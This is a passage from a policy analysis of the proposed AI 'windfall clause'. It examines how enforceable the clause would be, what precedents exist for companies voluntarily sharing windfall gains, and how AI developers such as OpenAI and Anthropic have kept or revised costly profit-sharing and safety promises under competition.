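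Moving abroad wouldn't cancel the contract, and the parties could agree at the start which country's law governed it. But directors' duties generally depend on where a company is incorporated, and a foreign court might have to enforce the judgment. Countries also differ on which pledges they enforce. According to Bridge, promissory estoppel in England is "a shield, not a sword", so it can help a defendant, but a charity can't use it to sue for an unpaid pledge. Scottish contracts don't require an exchange, while English and Welsh ones do. A one-sided pledge that was enforceable in California might therefore be unenforceable in England.

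A company couldn't cancel a cash debt by changing its charter. Payment in shares is less secure, because it may need a charter amendment, which a Delaware company's shareholders must approve. Bridge sees this vote as an obstacle to signing, but leaving it until the windfall would be worse, because shareholders would then be voting on whether to give away a fortune. If the distributor already held the shares, Delaware law would generally give it a vote on any amendment that harmed the shares' rights, even if the shares carried no other votes.

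### An opponent with trillions

*Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a 2020 critique by the AI safety researcher, argued that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. Under the clause's illustrative function, though, the company would owe only about $1.7 trillion in the 2060 economy, so it would have no reason to spend more than that. Even a bill of $488 billion would give it a strong incentive to fight, because each percentage point off the distributor's chance of winning would be worth nearly $5 billion to the company. The distributor might have little to spend except what it had saved from the small early payments.

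O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and that the contract name courts with broad jurisdiction in countries where enforcement works well. They would also give the distributor a stake in the company, and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in a lawsuit.

The company would have to keep some of these promises while breaking its main promise to pay, and a company that refused to pay might also refuse to lend its opponent its best AI. It would be safer to put money for legal fees in an independent account at the start, and the distributor might be able to hire a rival's AI. If the distributor owned shares, the directors would owe it duties as a shareholder, so it could challenge them as an owner as well as a creditor.

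None of this would help much if the company could intimidate the court. O'Keefe and colleagues hope the clause would slightly reduce a successful company's power, but acknowledge that a contract can't solve the wider problem of preserving the rule of law. A tax authority would face the same problem, though it would start with more powers.

### Powers that a contract could copy

| Task | Tax authority | Distributor with an ordinary contract | What the contract could add |
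|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the company owes | Can demand records and estimate the bill | Relies on published accounts unless it sues | A right to inspect the books, with an outside auditor |
| Collecting | Can often collect before a dispute ends, or make others withhold the money | Usually has to win in court first | Payment into an independent account during a dispute |
| Punishing refusal | Can charge penalties, and the state can prosecute fraud | Usually recovers the debt and interest | Higher interest, but not so high that a judge calls it a penalty |

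The power to collect the money before a dispute is settled may matter most. Oil producers who challenged the 1980 tax had to pay it before they could sue, and refiners had usually already withheld the money. A company that had signed a windfall clause would keep the money until the dispute ended. At the 10% discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues use, delaying a $488 billion payment for ten years without interest would save the company about $318 billion in present value, even if it lost the case and paid in full.

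Charging interest at the company's own cost of capital would remove that gain. So would requiring the company to pay any disputed sum into an independent account, although the distributor might need a court order if the company refused. A bank that already held enough of the company's shares as security could sell them without the company's cooperation.

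## Have companies in other industries kept promises to share windfalls?

Companies have sometimes shared unexpected gains that no court could have forced them to share. The best-documented example comes from the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), under which British governments paid private companies to build and run hospitals, prisons and roads, usually for 25 to 35 years. In 2002 the industry accepted a voluntary code that gave the public 30% of one kind of windfall.

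### The refinancing code

A PFI company typically borrowed about 90% of the money for a project and raised the rest from shareholders. Lenders charged more while the building work could still go wrong. Once the hospital or prison had opened, the company could borrow on better terms and pay its shareholders sooner. Because the shareholders had put in so little, their returns could jump. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *PFI refinancing update* (2002) that shareholders in the company behind Fazakerley prison in Liverpool saw their annual return rise from 16% to 39% after a 1999 refinancing. The Prison Service received £1 million of the £10.7 million gain, but only after rejecting offers of £100,000 and £300,000.

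Only about a quarter of the early contracts gave the public a share of such gains. Officials wanted a 50% share in new contracts and could write it into the terms, but they could not rewrite the old ones. They settled for a code under which companies would generally hand over 30% of future gains on contracts that had no sharing clause. The Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' group, supported the code. If a company refused to pay, the public authority had no legal remedy.

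The companies agreed to the code before most of the gains existed, as they would with a windfall clause. But these gains were much easier to foresee than an AI windfall is, because some companies were already planning to refinance and everyone had seen what happened at Fazakerley.

The companies also had self-interested reasons to agree. They told the National Audit Office that they had entered the talks under strong official pressure, and that large unshared gains might damage the market for future PFI contracts, which many of them hoped to win. Some refinancings also needed the public authority's consent, usually because they increased what it would owe if it ended the contract early. The authority could refuse unless it received its 30%.

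### What the public received

In December 2002 officials told MPs they expected the code to bring in £175 million to £200 million. By February 2006 the public sector had secured £71.5 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Update on PFI debt refinancing and the PFI equity market* (2006).

| Refinancings under the code | Total gain | Public share | Percentage shared |
|---|---|---|---|
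| Norfolk and Norwich Hospital | £115.5 million | £33.9 million | 29.3% |
| Bromley Hospital | £45.3 million | £14.2 million | 31.3% |
| Darent Valley Hospital | £33.4 million | £11.7 million | 35.0% |
| 14 others that followed the code | £48.2 million | £11.7 million | 24.3% |
| 3 that shared nothing, against the code | £4.8 million, plus an undisclosed sum | None | 0% |
| All 20 | £247.2 million | £71.5 million | 28.9% |

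Broken promises explain very little of the shortfall. If all 20 refinancings had paid a flat 30% of their disclosed gains, the public would have received about £74 million, only £2.7 million more than it did. The forecast was wrong mainly because companies refinanced less than officials had expected. About 150 early projects looked potentially suitable, and raising £175 million at 30% would have required gains of about £583 million.

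The forecast was rough, since officials had based it on a handful of completed deals. Refinancing also slowed sharply in 2005, after the National Audit Office criticised the Norfolk and Norwich and Darent Valley deals and the Treasury told authorities to examine proposals more strictly. The code may also have put companies off some smaller deals, since they now had to negotiate with an authority and give it 30% of a modest gain.

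Asenova, Beck and Toms (2007), in *The Limits of Market-Based Governance and Accountability*, judge the code much more harshly. They put receipts at about £93 million by December 2006 and conclude that it had effectively failed to deliver what the public was promised. They also quote the official explanation for stopping at 30%, that asking for more would have increased the risk of companies rejecting the code or avoiding compliance. So compliance was high partly because companies were asked for an amount they were willing to pay.

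### How companies paid less

All three refinancings that broke the code were of road projects. Balfour Beatty and WS Atkins, which owned two of the projects, signed their new loans five weeks after the code was published. They said they had been negotiating since the previous year and would probably have dropped the deals if they had been required to share the gains. The public lost £1.7 million. The third company, Roadlink, refinanced in 2004 and never disclosed its gain to the auditors, though the Highways Agency believed it was under £1 million.

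Balfour Beatty and WS Atkins had not needed the Highways Agency's consent, but the companies at the Norfolk and Norwich and Darent Valley hospitals needed the hospital trusts to accept longer contracts and larger liabilities. The two hospital deals supplied nearly two-thirds of the money raised under the code. This suggests that consent mattered a good deal, although the Highways Agency obtained £4 million from two other road refinancings.

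Some of the £71.5 million was payment for extra risk. The Norfolk and Norwich company increased its borrowing from £200 million to £306 million, and its investors' return rose to 60%. If the trust ended the contract early, it could now owe up to £257 million. The trust had also agreed to take its £34 million gradually over 35 years, while the investors took theirs at once.

Companies could lawfully pay less than 30% too. The code let investors keep any gain needed to bring their return to what they had forecast when bidding. The Norfolk and Norwich investors had forecast 19% and were earning 16%, so £5.8 million of their gain was exempt, even though the refinancing then took them far past 19%. At Darent Valley, the company argued that the normal method of valuing the gain would give the trust too much. After long negotiations, they agreed on a different discount rate, which cost the trust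 £1.4 million. The table still shows Darent Valley sharing 35% because the percentage is calculated from the agreed value of the gain.

The code's largest exemption was for share sales. An investor who sold a stake in a successful project owed nothing, however large the profit. Some investors may have sold instead of refinancing, but the National Audit Office found that projects whose investors had changed were more likely to have refinanced than other projects. The exemption therefore probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

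When the auditors suggested that the exemption for below-forecast returns was too generous, the Treasury answered that changing the code could jeopardise the whole arrangement, as the companies had also said. A voluntary promise is therefore hard to tighten once its loopholes become obvious, because those who made it can withdraw.

The record of who had paid was also unreliable. The Treasury told MPs that 10 of the first 11 projects refinanced under the code had shared 30% or more (Hansard, 2004). But the two Balfour Beatty and WS Atkins deals dated from November 2002 and had shared nothing, so the Treasury must have left out at least one of them. The auditors found the two deals by surveying projects across government.

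PFI companies were also protected from competition, unlike AI developers. A PFI company already had a contract for decades of income, so it could not lose its hospital to a rival by sharing part of a refinancing gain. The code is good evidence that companies will share money when the state can cause them problems, but it provides little evidence about whether they will share when competitors are putting pressure on them.

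### The supermarkets and their rates relief

British supermarkets compete fiercely, and in December 2020 several gave up a windfall within days of one another. When the pandemic began, the government had cancelled a year of business rates, a tax on commercial property, for all retailers. Many shops then had to close, while supermarkets stayed open and sold more food. Press criticism had built up by early November, when a Times headline listed in TaxWatch's *Supermarket Super Tax Breaks* read "Big grocers told to repay business rates billions".

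On 2 December Tesco, the largest chain, said it would repay all £585 million of its relief. Morrisons said the same day it would give up £274 million, and Sainsbury's followed, according to Morningstar's *J Sainsbury follows rivals to forego business rates relief*. Asda, Aldi and Lidl gave up theirs within days. TaxWatch puts the total recouped from retailers at £1.9 billion.

Tesco's decision to repay likely influenced the other supermarkets. Press criticism may have pushed all the companies in the same direction, but none repaid during the first month or so of it, and the others moved almost together once Tesco had acted. A supermarket that kept the money would now have looked greedy beside its main competitor. The others could also repay without giving their largest rival an advantage.

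Evans (2020), in *Supermarket stocks get thumbs up from City traders*, reported that the repayments cost the three listed chains well over £1 billion but did not hurt their share prices. Sainsbury's softened the effect on shareholders by saying it would put dividends ahead of reducing its debt that year.

In the company's announcement, Tesco (2020), the chairman called repayment "the right thing to do" and said Tesco was financially strong enough to afford it. The company also said the pandemic would cost it about £725 million, more than the relief it had received. It was therefore debatable whether the relief was a windfall, and Tesco could have defended keeping it. The repayment was voluntary, since Tesco offered the money almost three weeks before the government published its guidance, *Repaying your business rates relief* (2020), on 22 December.

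But the supermarkets had not promised to repay. They chose to when they knew exactly how much they had gained and could see that the worst risks had passed. A windfall clause would bind directors by contract, which should make payment more likely, but the bill would also be far larger. Tesco's £585 million was roughly 1% of its annual sales. All the relief that retailers returned would cover less than two days of the $488 billion annual payment in the 2060 example.

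### AstraZeneca's vaccine

In 2020 AstraZeneca agreed to develop and sell a Covid vaccine invented at Oxford University. Before it knew whether there would be any windfall to share, the company promised to make no profit on the vaccine during the pandemic and to keep charging poorer countries no more than cost afterwards. Johnson & Johnson made a similar promise about its own vaccine. Pfizer and Moderna did not, and their vaccines together brought in more than $50 billion in revenue in 2021.

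Pfizer and Moderna felt much less pressure to follow than Morrisons and Sainsbury's had. Governments needed every dose they could get and were unlikely to refuse an effective vaccine because its maker was earning a profit. Giving up the profit left AstraZeneca with less money for other research than it might have had, but it could keep its promise without losing customers because selling at cost made its vaccine cheaper.

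In November 2021 AstraZeneca said it would start taking a modest profit on new orders, while still supplying poorer countries at cost. The World Health Organization did not declare the global emergency over until May 2023. AstraZeneca could argue that it had promised to forgo profits only during the pandemic, and that the disease was becoming a permanent part of life. Its promise had not tied the end of the pandemic to the WHO's decision, so the company had considerable freedom to decide when its obligation ended.

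It is hard to call this a breach, and the company sold a very large number of doses on the terms it had promised. But it ended the arrangement for richer customers around the time it could expect to sell to them commercially. A windfall clause that lapsed when "the transition to advanced AI" was over, or when governments had "adequate" policies of their own, would also let a signatory choose when its promise ended. Drafters could avoid this by naming an outside body to decide, or by giving the clause no end date.

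### Google's 1%

Google made its promise when its profits were small, and they later became enormous. In that respect, it is the closest of these cases to a windfall clause. In its 2004 stock market flotation documents, Google said it would contribute "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" to a foundation, along with employees' time. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this as a precedent and say Google followed through in 2005. That year it set aside 3 million shares, then about 1% of the company, to give away over up to 20 years. It put much of the work in Google.org, a division of the company that could invest in businesses and lobby in ways a charity could not.

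Google earned about $400 million after tax in 2004, so the promised 1% of profits was about $4 million. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024, and 1% of that is about $1 billion, or 250 times as much.

Whether Google has kept that part of the promise depends on what counts as a contribution. It gives charities free search advertising worth up to $10,000 a month each. Google can reach $1 billion quite easily if it values the advertisements at the price a business would pay, but it would need to give far more in cash if it counts only what they cost to provide. The words "in some form" allow either method, and Google didn't promise anyone a yearly account of its gifts and profits. An outsider can confirm that Google started the programme but can't readily check the 1%.

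The promise was also unusually easy to keep. Giving 1% never threatened Google's ability to compete, and the founders who made the promise have held a majority of shareholder votes ever since.

### An offer that the recipient refused

The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb, and it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare, equivalent to between $22 million and $109 million in 2015. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

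O'Keefe and colleagues treat the offer as a precedent for sharing a massive, unexpected profit. The offer is better evidence of what a frightened company will propose than of what the public will receive. The intended beneficiaries had no say, and the official who spoke for them shared the company's interest in keeping quiet. A distributor under a windfall clause would at least have a duty to accept the money.

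### Billionaires, founders and the trouble with counting

Wealthy people have made many similar promises. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates launched with Warren Buffett, make a non-binding promise to give away more than half of their wealth. The Founders Pledge, a separate charity, asks technology entrepreneurs to make a legally binding promise to give away a set percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares.

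The totals raised from Giving Pledge signatories and from founders who pledge a share of their sale proceeds can't show how often each group keeps its promises. A Giving Pledge signatory may leave the money in a will, so a living billionaire who has given away very little has not yet broken the pledge. A founder owes nothing until a sale. Suppose 100 founders promise 5% of their proceeds, ten of them sell, and nine pay. Only 9% of the founders have given anything, but 90% of those who owed money have paid, and the second figure is the one that matters for a windfall clause.

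The Founders Pledge is a better model than the Giving Pledge, because a sale of shares has a date and a price, and gives the founder cash to pay with. A billionaire's wealth can grow faster than they give it away, and no one has to determine whether they have given half until they die. O'Keefe and colleagues cite psychological research in which people gave more when they committed in advance, partly because they disliked giving up money they already regarded as theirs. They accept that this might apply to a company's managers but not to the company itself. It might not apply to the managers either if they took over after the promise was made.

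Some owners have given their business away. Newman's Own, a food company, passes all its profits to the charitable foundation that owns it, so the foundation doesn't have to persuade other shareholders to give up the money every year.

### What the kept promises have in common

| Case | Had the gain arrived when the company promised or offered to share it? | What did others in the industry do? | What did the public receive? |
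|---|---|---|---|
| PFI refinancing code | No, but it was foreseeable | Most followed the code | £71.5 million by February 2006 |
| Supermarkets' rates relief | Yes | Several matched Tesco within days | £1.9 billion from all retailers |
| AstraZeneca's vaccine | No | One large rival made a similar promise, two did not | Vaccine at cost until new orders after November 2021, and for longer in poorer countries |
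| Google's 1% | Mostly not | They had made no joint promise | Shares, grants and services of disputed value |
| Union Minière's offer | Yes | No rival was involved | Nothing |

The companies that paid could all afford to. PFI investors kept about 70% of their gains, Tesco gave up about 1% of a year's sales, and Google promised 1% of its profits. AstraZeneca gave up the whole profit on one product, but it had many others. An AI company that paid $488 billion under a windfall clause would also keep about 90% of its profit, so the percentage is in line with these cases. But it could gain far more by refusing. Balfour Beatty and WS Atkins saved only £1.7 million by not sharing, which was hardly worth a long fight with a government that awarded them contracts.

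Publicity helped most where customers or officials could act on it. Shoppers could compare Tesco with Sainsbury's, and ministers could turn against PFI. Google's promise attracted attention in 2004, but few people have had a reason to check it since. A windfall clause that stayed dormant for decades would probably resemble Google's promise more than Tesco's, unless small early payments and published accounts kept people interested.

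Fear of the state played a part in several cases, though governments seldom explicitly threatened a tax. PFI companies wanted future contracts and sometimes needed consent, and Union Minière feared nationalisation. The supermarkets had received their windfall from a government that could have asked for it back. Google faced no comparable threat and promised a much smaller share. These companies were also clearly weaker than the governments they dealt with, which may not be true of a company earning 1% of gross world product.

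Having a recipient who wanted the money also mattered. Each PFI authority had a financial interest in claiming its 30% and advisers who could check the calculation. Tesco could name the governments it meant to repay. But part of Google's contribution went to its own division, and Union Minière could not find anyone to accept its cheque.

These cases are few and unrepresentative. O'Keefe and colleagues collected several of them to show that a windfall clause was less unusual than it looked, not to estimate how often companies keep their word. Such lists tend to include promises that companies kept and may miss those they quietly dropped. The supermarkets are not typical either. According to Retail Gazette's *Tesco to pay government £585m it saved from business rates holiday*, the relief was worth £10.1 billion to all businesses, so more than 80% of it was never returned. Much of that went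 to shops and restaurants that badly needed it, but some presumably went to profitable companies that nobody criticised.

The PFI code is the only case here with something close to a complete count. Of 20 refinancings, 17 (85%) followed its terms. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of independent decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The decisions were not independent, since two of the three refinancings that broke the code had the same owners, and the same investors led all three large hospital deals.

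## Have AI companies kept costly promises as competition grew?

In March 2019 OpenAI promised to limit what investors and employees could earn from its new company, OpenAI LP, but it removed the limit in October 2025. Any returns above the limit belonged to the OpenAI nonprofit, which controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. The promise would have given away more of an extreme profit than the 2020 windfall clause would.

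### The 2019 cap

OpenAI's first-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the nonprofit received any of the excess. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to agree on lower multiples as its prospects improved. Microsoft was not in the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so its cap was presumably different.

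As a windfall function, OpenAI's cap had a rate of 0% up to the limit and 100% above it, so it fails O'Keefe and colleagues' aim of incentive alignment. To protect the nonprofit's share, OpenAI let only a minority of its directors own stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts. But OpenAI also said it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

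OpenAI's profit cap seems to have tightened for new investors and then loosened for everyone. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the evidence. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently meaning for new investors. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the post appeared.

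A yearly rise of 20% would have lifted a cap of 100 times to about 1,540 times after 15 increases. An investor whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would fall further behind the cap each year and might never reach it.

### Pressure from investors

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, explains why the company wanted to abandon the structure. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The lawyers replied that OpenAI had to compete with much richer companies. Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google had committed $75 billion.

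OpenAI's lawyers told a regulator in a letter that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure soon. The lawyers were trying to persuade the regulator, but this part of the letter is fairly credible because it did not help them show that the charity's interests had driven the change. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a freelance journalist concluded that OpenAI's greatest fear was apparently anything that slowed its fundraising.

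The lawyers blamed the structure as a whole, so it's hard to know how much of the trouble came from the cap. The restructuring removed the cap but left the nonprofit in control, which suggests that investors objected more to the cap. However, the attorneys general had also pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control.

OpenAI dropped the cap at about the time it might have begun to cost the company's first investors money. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019, those investors had made about 100 times their money on paper when it was valued at $300 billion in 2025, before accounting for the new shares it had issued.

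### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. Under the final plan, the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation exchanged its claim on all profits above the caps for ordinary shares.

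OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake as 26%, worth about $130 billion when the deal closed on 28 October 2025. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the other 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It gets these shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number grows with the share price. OpenAI has described the extra shares only as "significant additional equity".

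Jennings had unusual authority over the deal because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries were "all of humanity". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction and sought, among other things, fair financial treatment for the nonprofit. The conditions she announced mostly concerned safety and control. For example, the Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a model's release.

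Bonta's agreement with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025) is based on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. He relied on information from OpenAI and its advisers. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control. The agreement doesn't fix the Foundation's percentage stake, which will shrink whenever OpenAI issues new shares to others.

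The profit cap doesn't appear in either attorney general's document. An outsider can't tell from these documents what value anyone placed on the claim the nonprofit gave up.

### What the charity gained and lost

The sum of all the private caps isn't public either, so an example needs an assumption. Suppose investors had put in $100 billion at an average cap of ten times and employees had no separate claim. Private holders could then take out $1 trillion before the nonprofit received the rest. If V is the total amount available to the company's owners, the two arrangements give the charity:

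old structure = V − $1 trillion, or nothing if V is smaller than that

new structure = 0.26 × V, plus anything from the warrant

| Value of the company | Nonprofit under the old caps | Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The middle row is close to OpenAI's present valuation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI raises $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion private valuation* (2026) relayed the $1.25 trillion figure in November. The nonprofit would do equally well under either arrangement at a valuation of about $1.35 trillion. The example leaves out a second, capped stake that the nonprofit held under the old structure, which would have paid it something even at $500 billion.

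If the company were worth $10 trillion, the Foundation would need to own about 90% of it to match the old arrangement, and the warrant is very unlikely to bring it that much. The Foundation therefore gave up most of its share of an extreme success in return for a large stake in a moderate one.

Whether this was a good trade depends on the chance of extreme success. Ignoring the warrant, if the company will be worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion, the old claim has the higher expected value when the chance of $10 trillion is above about 2%. If the warrant raised the Foundation's stake to 35% in the $10 trillion case, the threshold would be 2.3%. People who expect AI to transform the economy, as OpenAI's founders did, would presumably put the chance higher than that.

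The reported 20% annual increase in the caps could reverse this result. Private claims of $1 trillion would grow to about $2.5 trillion after five increases, $6.2 trillion after ten and $15.4 trillion after 15. If OpenAI took 15 years to reach $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old structure and at least $2.6 trillion under the new one. The old structure would give the nonprofit more only if OpenAI reached $10 trillion within about 11 years. If the reports are right, much of the nonprofit's loss may have come from an earlier change to the caps that OpenAI never announced.

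### Was it a broken promise?

OpenAI argues that the nonprofit is better off with money it can use soon. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the company's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), said the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", meaning before AI matches people at most valuable work. He announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health research and making society more resilient to AI, but gave no deadline. OpenAI's lawyers added that if the company couldn't raise enough money to compete, companies with no charitable mission would control the most powerful AI. A claim on OpenAI's distant profits might then be worth nothing.

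Critics reply that OpenAI's nonprofit sold its most valuable asset too cheaply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that it had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and ended up with 26%. He compares the deal to a mugger settling for half of your money. But he thinks the first plan would have been much worse and that the 26% is worth more than OpenAI says.

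Other critics doubt that the nonprofit can bargain with a company it supposedly controls. Weissman called that control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Experts told CalMatters that the company could end up in charge in many ways (republished in San Jose Inside as *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*).

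On the evidence so far, the change was a renegotiation. The nonprofit's board accepted different terms, two attorneys general declined to object, and the courts that heard Musk's complaint never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. The new terms also give the charity something valuable. But they are weaker than the old ones if profits are very large, which is the case a windfall clause is meant to cover, unless the old caps really were rising by 20% a year.

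The deal's main weakness was that the company had no independent counterparty. When it closed, Altman and all but one of the other Foundation directors also sat on the company's board. Moelis gave Delaware a separate opinion, and independent advisers worked for the nonprofit's board, but the deal didn't need approval from anyone whose only job was to collect the windfall. A distributor that shared no directors with the company might have asked for a higher price or refused the deal.

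The charity has given away little of its wealth so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the charity made about $41 million in grants in 2025, less than 0.03% of its holdings at the end of the year, although it had received its new shares only two months earlier. The holdings included $26.8 billion for rights to more shares, presumably the warrant.

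### What Anthropic has pledged

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, has also made several promises. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company announced a fund that is to receive 5% of its shares. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline.

This resembles a windfall function because the public's share rises with the company's success, but the wording allows very different results. Suppose Anthropic's value reaches ten times the baseline. If each 50% step is measured from the previous one, the company will have passed five steps, and the fund could own 15% of it. If each step is 50% of the original baseline, the company will have passed 18, and the fund could own 41%. The board may also choose to add nothing, which would leave the fund at 5%.

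Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). About half of its employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that these promises together cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. The 5% fund accounts for only a quarter of that, and the rest depends mostly on individuals' donations and the company's matching gifts. Employees can't take back shares they have already given to a charity, but founders who have promised to give later can still change their minds.

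Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 doesn't seem to have made these pledges legally binding. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for the sale, gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors could serve that purpose in many ways besides giving away shares. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue them for neglecting it. Investors may sue over misleading statements in a filing, but the pledges' intended beneficiaries would still have no claim to the money.

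Anthropic has one protection that OpenAI lacks. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of its directors, so it could choose people who would add to the fund or defend it. But the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust.

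Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test would come if public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic hasn't faced that test with its fund, because the company keeps control of the shares until it decides to spend them.

### Other developers and the politics of sharing

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have apparently made no comparable promise to share AI profits. Google's 1% pledge of 2004 covered the whole company and was made long before it had an AI business. OpenAI's lawyers described xAI as a public benefit corporation without a charitable mission, and CNBC later reported that xAI had given up its public benefit status in 2024.

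Some of the people who run these companies have made personal pledges, but none of these would oblige Meta, xAI or OpenAI to pay anything if the company earned a windfall. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, using a limited liability company instead of a charitable foundation. Musk and Altman have both signed the Giving Pledge.

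In 2026 developers talked more about industry-wide arrangements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the main challenge might become "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits". Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had met Senator Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund that would own shares in AI companies. *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake* (Torres, 2026) relayed reports from other outlets that by July Altman was suggesting that OpenAI give 5% of its equity to a US sovereign wealth fund. That stake would be worth about $62 billion at OpenAI's November valuation.

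Companies risk little by making proposals like these, because they owe nothing until a government acts. The proposals also came while politicians were discussing much larger compulsory stakes, so offering 5% might have been a way to avoid giving up more. But they fit the competition models' predictions, because a levy on every developer leaves none of them at a disadvantage.

### Promises about safety

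AI developers have a longer record of promises about safety than about sharing profits. Keeping safety promises usually takes time or computing power, which matter more during a race than a share of later profits does. Developers' record on these promises is therefore a fair guide to whether a company will keep its word under competitive pressure, but a poorer guide to whether it would share its profits after winning.

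In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. Nine more joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 using what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting trained models, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

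A company could score low without breaking its word. It might have excellent security but publish nothing about it, and some companies had fewer products to which the commitments applied. The results show how hard it is for outsiders to check a promise that includes no duty to report. A windfall clause would be easier to check, because listed companies publish audited profits.

The White House accord of September 2026 appears not to cover profits. The deadlines Reuters reported in December concern internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls.

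OpenAI made a more precise promise in July 2023, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team. The team would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, the critic of the windfall clause, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing the 20%.

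OpenAI could say that it had four years to deliver, and it moved some of the work to other teams. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that total tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total after one year and less than 1% after three. Even so, a team inside the company couldn't get the computing power it had been publicly promised while other teams wanted the same chips. The windfall clause avoids part of this problem by tying payments to the size of the world economy, so that growth doesn't make them trivial.

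Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company weakening a promise because of its competitors. The first version, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. A revision in October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

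Anthropic had kept an important part of the policy before then. In May 2025 it introduced stricter security and limits on weapons-related answers for a new model, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold. These measures cost money and annoyed some customers, but Anthropic could still release the model, so they cost it far less than a pause would have.

Anthropic's position has not changed since. Mowshowitz interprets the stock market filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators, but will slow the most advanced development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI.

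Anthropic could revise its safety policy without anyone else's consent, and OpenAI could end its profit cap with the consent of only a nonprofit that had nearly the same directors. A signatory to a windfall clause would need the distributor's consent to change the terms. It would also have a weaker excuse, because paying about a tenth of an enormous profit wouldn't give a rival the lead the way a six-month pause might. But it could still argue, as OpenAI successfully did in 2025, that investors would not fund it on the old terms. It could make that argument years before it owed anything, when the distributor would find it hardest to disprove.
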